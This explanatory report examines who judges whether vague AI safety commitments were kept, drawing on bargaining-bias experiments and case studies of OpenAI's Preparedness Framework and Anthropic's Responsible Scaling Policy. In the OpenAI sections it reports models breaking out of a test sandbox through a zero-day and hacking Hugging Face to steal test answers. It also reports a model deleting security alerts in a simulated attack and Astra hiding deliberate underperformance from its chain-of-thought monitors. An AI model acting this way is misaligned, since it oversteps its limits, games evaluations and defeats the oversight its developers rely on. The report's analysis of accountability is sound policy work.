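# Who decides afterward whether a vague AI safety commitment was kept

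## What makes a safety commitment vague, and who can judge it

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and many governments, have published promises about how they will keep those systems safe. A company may promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back if its protections fall short. Most of these promises began as voluntary statements. Many use open-ended words such as "adequate", "meaningful" or "appropriate", so deciding whether a promise was kept requires judgment.

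Whether a vague commitment was kept is usually judged after the model has shipped or the deadline has passed, when the company has a strong interest in being found to have kept it. The judge may be the company itself, a reviewer it invited, an academic, a journalist, a watchdog group, a parliament, a court, a regulator or a paid auditor, and the verdict can depend on who judges.

Company safety frameworks contain good examples of vague wording. These published documents set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The research group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reprints passages from the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

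Amazon's framework commits its developers to apply "appropriate safeguards" when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a capability threshold, meaning the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires safeguards or a halt. A judge would first have to decide what the evaluations demonstrated, which is hard if a score was borderline or if nobody ran the right test. The judge would then have to choose a standard for "appropriate", since safeguards that compare well with those of rival companies might still be inadequate for the danger.

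OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For biology, reaching that threshold depends on whether the model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Both "sufficiently" and "meaningful" are open-ended, and a company that reads "meaningful" narrowly enough never has to decide whether the risks are sufficiently minimized.

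Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, committed to developing "detailed dangerous capability evaluations" before deploying "frontier coding models". The commitment ties the work to an event, which makes it look firmer, but somebody has to decide which models count as frontier models. If a model does not count, the commitment allows Magic to release it without developing the evaluations.

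### Meaning, conduct and authority

People arguing about whether a company kept a promise tend to confuse what the words mean, what the company did, and who has the authority to decide both. Two engineers can agree about every filter a company installed and still disagree about whether the filters were "appropriate". Lawyers who agree on a strict reading of the promise may never find out what the company installed. Either question can stay open indefinitely unless somebody has the authority to settle it. With a purely voluntary pledge, often only the company that made it has that authority, an arrangement known as self-assessment.

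Outsiders have the most trouble judging a company's conduct. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes a knowledge gap between the people who implement a framework and almost everyone else, including the company's own board, senior managers and employees on other projects. To address this, the paper proposes a compliance review, in which an outside party checks whether the company followed its own policy. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the policy, and how the company carries it out, is good enough for the risk.

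The distinction works well for a promise such as "we will run this test before release", but much less well for open-ended wording. To decide whether Amazon applied appropriate safeguards, a reviewer has to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which is a question of adequacy. A reviewer who uses their own judgment is no longer simply checking against the company's text, while one who adopts the company's view can confirm only that the company did what it thought appropriate.

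### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is fixed in advance, usually with a number or a date, from standards, whose content is left for someone to judge afterward. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions is a standard. Whoever drafts a rule has to work out what it requires at the start, when little is known. Under a standard, whoever judges the case does this later, so the choice of judge matters far more than it does under a rule.

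Standards have advantages over numerical thresholds while a technology is changing. Microsoft explains in its framework that it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. A numerical threshold needs a test, and tests go out of date. A year after a score singles out one worrying model, every model on the market may reach it. A developer can also train a model to score higher or lower on a known test without changing how dangerous the model is. And a list of numerical thresholds covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

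Two of the twelve companies, xAI and Magic, rely much more on numbers than the others do. However, xAI introduces its quantitative thresholds as ones it "may utilize", and a precise figure is not binding if the company has said only that it may use it.

In practice, many frameworks mix the two forms. OpenAI's biological threshold is a standard with a fixed reference point, because the judge is to compare the model's help with the tools available in 2021. If the reference point moved, the judge would compare each new model with the help the previous model already provided, and the added danger would look small every time. Some companies do accept a moving comparison. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already deployed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework instead narrowed a standard with an example. Its threshold covered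 models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make weapons, and it gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. The example rules out some readings of the threshold but doesn't clarify what "significantly" means.

The wording can also change, since all twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, according to METR. Revision makes sense for the same reason that standards do, but a judge has to establish which version was in force on the relevant date.

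### From voluntary pledges to law

The main pledges came in quick succession.

- July 2023: seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments on testing, security and openness.
- September 2023: Anthropic published the first company safety framework.
- November 2023: at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI.
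- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks of their own. Four more joined later, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025.
- July 2025: the EU issued its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to define tiers of risk that are "measurable".
- January 2026: California's SB 53 took effect. It obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

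The last two steps changed who can have the final word, but they changed the wording much less because companies still write their own frameworks under both. A term like "appropriate safeguards" can therefore move from a voluntary document into a legal duty without anyone having decided what it means, and the official who enforces the duty then has to interpret it.

### Motivated reinterpretation

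Motivated reinterpretation means settling on the reading of a promise that suits one's interests, knowingly or not. A person acting in good faith can seem to weigh the possible readings carefully and still choose the convenient one more often than chance would predict.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a small experiment by the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis on how people interpret "fair" pay. Participants heard that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours, and were asked to name fair pay for the ten-hour worker. Those who imagined themselves as that worker said $35.24 on average, and those who imagined someone else in the role said $30.29. Equal hourly rates would give about $35.71, and equal pay for taking part would give $25. Both principles are defensible, and people leaned toward the one that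 paid them more. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found the same tendency in simulated negotiations where failing to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer then tested whether a person's role causes the lean, and whether the lean prolongs disputes, in an experiment reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). The economist Claudia Landeo describes the method in detail in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (2014), a survey of this research. Autor gives the stakes in a set of lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006).

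The participants, who were law and public policy students, worked in pairs. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the car driver. Both received the same 27 pages of testimony and other evidence from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had them. The researchers had given the file to a judge in Texas, who set an award of $30,560. The students knew that the judge had ruled but did not know the amount.

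Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down the settlement they considered fair and their best guess at the judge's award, with a $1 bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of it. The pair then had six rounds over thirty minutes to settle. In each round, both sides submitted offers simultaneously. If the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint; otherwise, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. If they had not settled after six rounds, the judge's award applied. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

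The experiment varied when students learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they opened the file, and others only after they had read it and written down both judgments. By the time the bargaining began, everybody had the same evidence and knew their role.

When students learned their roles before the reading, plaintiffs and defendants predicted significantly different awards from the judge, each leaning toward their own side. They also disagreed about what would be fair, and each side gave more weight to the arguments that favoured it. When students learned their roles after the reading, the differences were smaller, more pairs settled, and they settled sooner. According to Autor, the design was based on the hypothesis that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made.

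Across a series of experiments by the same group, plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as large as defendants'. The 1997 experiment used the same accident file with 98 business students, who all knew their side from the start. The 26 control pairs differed by $21,783 on average in predicting the award, and nine failed to settle. The other 23 pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Their predictions differed by $4,676 on average, and only one pair failed to settle.

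Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in a laboratory. Early knowledge of roles again made settlement less frequent, but the effect was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. They still judged the replication a success, and they attributed the drop in settlements entirely to how students weighed the legal arguments. Early knowledge of roles therefore seems to reduce settlement, though the size of the reduction is less certain.

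Spamann (2024) points out that these disputes centred on facts, and that being a party differs from being an advocate. A dispute over what "adequate" means is closer to a legal question than to a question about who caused a collision. The better evidence here is a study by Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin, which Stark and Milyavsky (2019) summarise in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. First-year law students argued randomly assigned sides of a closely balanced appeal, and on average each side came to believe the merits favoured it.

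The obvious remedies for the bias do not work well. Babcock and colleagues found that telling people about it did not reduce it, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Stark and Milyavsky describe another experiment in which even an offer of 100 euros for an accurate prediction failed to reduce it. Listing the weaknesses of their own case reduced the bias among students in 1997, but a later study of practising lawyers with real cases could not reproduce the benefit. In Stark and Milyavsky's own study of 468 American law students, the same exercise reduced the bias in predictions of what a judge would do but failed to remove it from judgments of what was fair. That result is more troubling for anyone who has to interpret a promise, because judgments of what is "fair" or "appropriate", unlike predictions, have no right answer they can eventually be checked against.

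An AI company that judges its own promise is like the students who learned their side before reading the case file, except that billions of dollars are at stake instead of a few. The company already knows its side, so it can only partly use the 1995 remedy of reading the file first. The closest it can come is to write down what would count as a breach before the test results arrive, when it does not yet know which interpretation it will want.

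### Five facts to watch

Five facts about a case largely determine how much room the promiser has to reread its own words.

- Who reads the words. It may be a committee inside the company, a court or a hired specialist. Homewood and colleagues list accounting firms, law firms, consultancies and firms that test AI models among the possible reviewers, and these bring different skills. An accountant can establish that a safety committee met and signed a form, but may have no idea whether the test it relied on was any good.

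- Who holds the evidence. A reader who sees only published documents is judging the company's own account of its conduct. Internal reports, interviews with staff, and direct access to models and code each let the reader check more of that account.

- When the reading was fixed. A reviewer can apply the framework's text as it stands, or someone can first translate it into a list of specific controls that the company either has or lacks. The translation is where the interpreting happens. It protects against motivated reinterpretation only if it comes before anyone knows the results, and it matters a good deal who does it.

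- Who pays the judge. In a voluntary review the company chooses the reviewer, pays the fees and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The reviewer then has a side too, if a weaker one, and the bargaining experiments give little reason to think that professional honesty alone would cancel the effect.

- What follows a finding of breach. The possibilities that Homewood and colleagues consider run from no delay at all to holding back certain actions until the company complies in every area. Their most demanding package stops short of that, at compliance in key areas. Under their least demanding one, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place and delays nothing, so it could fail the review, announce that there had been one, and release the model on schedule.

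## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: a company interprets its own rule after release

OpenAI's safety framework is an unusually clear example of a company assessing itself. OpenAI published a rule, then published its own interpretation of that rule ten months later, on the day it released a model that the rule, on its plainest reading, covered.

### What the framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model counts as Critical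 if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The details are in a table with separate columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards. The later dispute turned on which column a phrase was in, so the layout matters. For High models, the risk and safeguard columns come to this:

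| Category | Risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | More frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | More cyberattacks on a larger scale. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's own controls | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" |
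| AI self-improvement | AI research begins to accelerate | Security controls |

Misuse means that a person uses the model to do harm. Misalignment means that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or breaking out of the computer environment they run it in. Internal deployment is the use of a model within the company, where it may have access to the company's own systems. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to cause severe harm with no human directing it.

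Two other passages are relevant to the cybersecurity row. A second table covers abilities that OpenAI studies but does not formally track, including long-range autonomy. The response listed for long-range autonomy requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". The report explains how severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and what risk remains.

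An appendix then lists claims that OpenAI could make to show that it has dealt with misalignment, including that the model reliably follows instructions, that monitoring would catch harmful actions, and that the model lacks autonomous capability. As evidence for the last claim, the appendix suggests showing that the model fails tests of long-range autonomy.

### Who applies it

People inside OpenAI make all the decisions. A panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision.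 Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of test results.

If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group decides. The framework has no similar clause for disagreements about what a safeguard requirement means. OpenAI may ask outside experts for their opinion, but they have no vote. So when the wording did come into question, the company's leadership had the final say by default.

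### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It explained its safety decisions in the safety report published with the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). This was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed all three of the company's test suites, which cover hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications, and start-to-finish attacks on a simulated network. It completed 80% of the simulated network scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI regarded passing all three suites as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was High.

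The card describes safeguards against misuse at length, but OpenAI had much less in place against misalignment during internal use. It had been monitoring its models' activity inside the company for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop an action in progress. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

OpenAI then added a note saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that a High cybersecurity rating required misalignment safeguards for any internal deployment. The company said it had meant that the safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that future versions would make this more explicit. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But it also lacked "robust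 evaluations and thresholding" for that ability, and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line.

Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, the California law that makes such frameworks binding. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the exchange in *Fortune*. The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

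OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the model had gone through the full governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Outside readers mostly disagreed with the company. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Some of these critics aren't neutral either, since Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project and Encode campaigns for stronger AI safeguards. A reading from before the dispute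 is better evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier online commentary on the second version, describes cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment", so its writer took the cybersecurity rating itself to be the trigger.

### Testing the two readings

The critics read the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of any model rated High in cybersecurity, while OpenAI interprets it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

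OpenAI's reading has a basis in the document. The risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and it lists the danger of a model bypassing the company's controls only in combination with long-range autonomy. If a model lacks that autonomy, the safeguards have no such danger to prevent. Elsewhere, the framework tells staff to identify the plausible routes to harm in a given deployment and choose safeguards that address them. The heading of the safeguards column also calls them "guidelines", although the entries below it begin with the word "Require".

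The second table is more ambiguous than the critics' case might suggest. Its column is headed "Potential response", and a neighbouring row refers to "the discovered capability". This wording suggests that the responses applied only after OpenAI had found the capability. The broadest reading of the passage on long-range autonomy would also have required a misalignment report for every model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, a much larger duty than the one in dispute.

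However, the text as a whole favours the critics. OpenAI wrote conditions into the safeguards column where it wanted them, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", but it wrote none about autonomy. The second table doesn't support OpenAI's reading either. If that table requires a misalignment report only for High models with long-range autonomy, it already covers those models in every category, so the cybersecurity row adds much only if it applies to models without proven autonomy. If the table requires a report for every High model, OpenAI owed one for GPT-5.3-Codex anyway.

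The appendix matters most, because it already gives autonomy a place in the process. Under the critics' reading, a company whose model cannot act autonomously has to report this and support the claim with tests, but it does not have to build pointless safeguards. This answers most of the argument from purpose. The readings then differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks long-range autonomy, while under its own reading it can go ahead so long as nobody has shown that the model has it.

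OpenAI had no robust tests of long-range autonomy, so it could not have properly supported the claim. The interpretation it announced removed the requirement it could not meet.

OpenAI also treats uncertainty about two capabilities differently in the card. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not rule that out either, at least not with robust tests.

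The card's evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one attack, the model set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model an average score of 0.88 out of 1 on sabotage tasks, against 0.66 for its predecessor, and noted that gains like this may weaken safety arguments that rest on a model's inability to do harm.

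On the other side, the model solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. Apollo's sabotage tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide what it was doing under realistic monitoring. A fair judge could not have determined whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The verdict would have depended almost entirely on the burden of proof, which OpenAI had settled in its own favour.

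Oddly, the note also rejects the idea that the framework requires safeguards for "any internal deployment", when the framework requires them only if that deployment is large-scale. OpenAI could have argued that its internal use was too small to count, but it did not do so in the card, which describes a monitoring system running over all internal use of Codex with standard tools.

None of this proves that OpenAI acted in bad faith. Its reading is possible, and people who drafted the rule in 2025 may well have had autonomy in mind. Drafting records or the advisory group's minutes might show this, but both are internal. Outsiders can see, however, that by the time OpenAI announced what the clause meant, it knew that the model was rated High, that its monitoring fell short and that the product was ready. Its position resembled that of the students in the bargaining experiments who knew their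 side before they opened the case file.

### The Hugging Face breach and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger model that it had not released had broken out of a locked-down test environment. They reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought the models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold.

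The framework rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if it meets either of two definitions. Under the first, a model equipped with tools can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. Under the second, a model given only a high-level goal can devise and execute novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

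Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold because they had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and chained several zero-days together. But he also said the breach may not have demonstrated enough if "all severity levels" has to include the gravest flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works.

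Only one of the definitions mentions severity. The definition about novel strategies fits the breach better, because the models had a very high-level goal, to pass a test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. But this definition is open-ended too, since somebody would have to decide whether the strategy was "novel" and whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target. They would need the logs of the attack and a good knowledge of Hugging Face's defences to do so.

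When *Fortune* asked whether the models met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer. A spokesperson said that the company was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. In early August, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it had assessed as High, and on September 1 it described another model as the first it had designated Critical. Neither model in the breach had therefore received that rating. OpenAI did not explain in those posts how it had applied the definitions to the two models.

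The breach also reopened the February argument. Johnston said that a model able to hack Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, and that the misalignment safeguards were therefore required even on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI's main remaining defence under the framework's text is that a test run may not count as "large-scale internal deployment". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring at the time concentrated on internal deployments of the most advanced models and on the largest training runs, and did not cover every training run or use of a model with tools. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the problem was that those safeguards were not operating where the company tested its models.

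### Whether OpenAI halted Astra

Astra, the model that OpenAI did designate Critical, was not involved in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. OpenAI said it was introducing stricter security controls, extending its monitoring to all work in which Astra acted as an agent, and pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

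Activities that met the controls could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, but the framework uses the word "halt".

The pause was substantial but partial. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On August 18, a significant number of other workloads were still waiting for the new controls. Smaller-scale training continued, partly to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards, and some Astra training and testing went ahead under the stricter rules. *Path to Astra* also links the two-week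 pause to the Hugging Face incident in July, so part or all of that pause may have come before the finding about Astra.

If "halt further development" means stopping all work to develop the model, OpenAI did not halt development. A sensible reader would allow safety testing during a halt, and probably some small training runs to test safeguards. It is harder to reconcile a halt with a policy that let any Astra workload proceed once it met the new security requirements.

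But the promise to halt is much weaker than it sounds. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard. The promise does not require OpenAI to build them first or have anyone else approve them. OpenAI published a list of stricter controls in the same post that announced the finding. If that list counts as a specification, the duty to halt ended the day it began. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. This is a stronger demand, but OpenAI's leadership decides when it has been met.

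Another reader might expect a specification like the one for High models, which fills two pages of the framework with requirements on access, networks, suppliers, monitoring and audits. The framework contains nothing equivalent for Critical models. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. It had not done so when it designated Astra Critical, although its statement was an expectation rather than a promise.

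The trigger for a halt is also open to argument. The framework requires a halt when a model has reached Critical, and on August 7 OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. In February, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on the same degree of doubt. For models that are only forecast to reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development but doesn't mention a halt. By September 1, when OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, it had already restarted the large training run and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, the framework never required it to halt.

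OpenAI did make sacrifices. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and it reported large delays to its research. It also announced the possible Critical finding before anyone outside the company could have known of it.

The rating was debatable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that company experts had the model attack a well-defended browser with almost no guidance. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, found that it could exploit zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully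 hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have argued that these results fell short of "many hardened real-world critical systems", but it didn't.

So OpenAI does not always choose the reading that suits it. But a Critical rating had also become much easier to accept. The 2025 text appeared to require OpenAI to halt development until it had a suitable standard, while in August 2026 the rating led to several weeks of partial delay.

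### The terms of Astra's release

On September 3, OpenAI released Astra, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, opening them first to a small group of testers. It planned to open them next to approved security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring to outside customers' use of the model with tools, and made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky.

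The framework allowed release only if these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the evidence that they did was mixed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test that gave a model very hard or impossible tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into harmful cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol.

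But Astra was also better at controlling what it revealed in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose and hide it, the monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model underperforming covertly, though it found no sign that Astra did this without instructions. Because "sufficiently" is open-ended, a cautious judge might have asked for better monitoring before a broad release, while another might have given more weight to the model's improved behaviour.

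In this case OpenAI did say who decided. The Safety Advisory Group recommended that the safeguards be considered sufficient, and leadership made the decision. The advisory group had an internal safeguards report, of which the public received a summary.

OpenAI also kept its February interpretation in the card for Astra. It wrote that the framework required safeguards for internal deployment because of Astra's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. The framework requires safeguards during development for any Critical model, autonomous or not, so OpenAI was now mentioning autonomy where it made no difference.

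### What outsiders could not see

Less is publicly known about the earlier decisions. In February, OpenAI said the Safety Advisory Group had judged that the misuse safeguards were sufficient and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It did not say who had decided what the disputed clause meant. The system card uses only "we" and "our intended meaning", and does not mention the board committee that could review the decision or the board that could reverse it. It is unknown whether anyone on the advisory group argued for the critics' reading, or what score on the proxy tests, if any, the group had set as enough to conclude that the model was autonomous.

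Some of this secrecy is justified. A full safeguards report on a model that can break into computers would help people who want to misuse it, and the framework allows OpenAI to redact what it publishes for safety or to protect intellectual property. But OpenAI could have publicly argued for its interpretation of a sentence in a public document without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI said the team still existed.

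OpenAI announced in August that it would change the framework to cover training and deployment together, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. In May the company had published a separate document on legal compliance that described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its current safeguards from research to release. No third version of the framework itself appears to have come out by early December 2026. The company's September post on Astra still linked to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the April 2025 text. Ten months after OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit, the clause about large-scale internal deployment still had its original wording, and the condition about autonomy was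 still in the column that describes the risk.

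## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: an internal officer, rewritten terms and an invited reviewer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has more often changed the wording of its safety framework, whereas OpenAI left its framework's wording alone and announced what the wording had meant. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and reached its ninth version in July 2026. Anthropic also made one person inside the company responsible for compliance, and later let the research group METR review its conclusions.

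### The officer, the board and the staff

The early versions of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which matched a degree of danger with a set of protections. The levels were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 was for models that had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It had a deployment standard, mostly to prevent misuse, and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights, the files that hold a trained model. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

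Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company first applied ASL-3 safeguards. Under it, the CEO and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the directors. Staff can report possible violations to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to retaliate. Complaints about the officer go to a board member. The officer updates the board on substantial cases of noncompliance. The board must approve any changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

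This makes one person responsible for compliance, which OpenAI's framework does not do. Co-founders have held the role: Sam McCandlish, then Jared Kaplan from October 2024, and McCandlish again by late 2026. A co-founder can find out what happened, so the knowledge gap that Homewood and colleagues describe is much less of a problem. But few people at Anthropic have a larger stake in a release. The officer also helps decide whether a model is ready and then receives the complaints that the decision was wrong.

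The trust is further from the product. It could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### What the company admitted

In October 2024, along with the second version of the policy, Anthropic published the results of its first review of its own compliance. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had been unclear how and where to record changes to its placeholder tests. In some evaluations, it might have got slightly better performance from the model by using standard techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that all of these posed minimal risk.

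The first two lapses are procedural. The third is closer to the substance of the policy, which depends on noticing when a model is strong. A test that omits ordinary techniques makes a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic said its models were still far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter, which is plausible for 2024. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its policies more flexible. The call for flexibility is reasonable, since the company had spent the three extra days improving its tests, but it is also what one would expect from a company that had just missed its own deadline.

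The lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 was more serious because the failure was in the safeguard itself. The company had promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that screen what users ask for and what the model produces. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the company's report, highlighted the admission that these classifiers had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed. The company then retrospectively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating stayed within "low".

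Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both sets of lapses, since outsiders reading its public documents would probably have found neither. But every lapse it listed is one the company itself recognises, such as a late test or a filter that did not cover what it should have. The lists include no disputes about what the policy's open-ended words required, and an officer who sincerely accepts the company's reading of those words has nothing to report.

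### Terms that changed as the thresholds came near

The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to defining the ASL-4 evaluations before it trained its first ASL-3 model. This helped guard against motivated reinterpretation, because the company had to describe the next level of danger before it had a model near that level. Similarly, the students in the 1995 experiment judged the accident file more evenly when they did not yet know their side.

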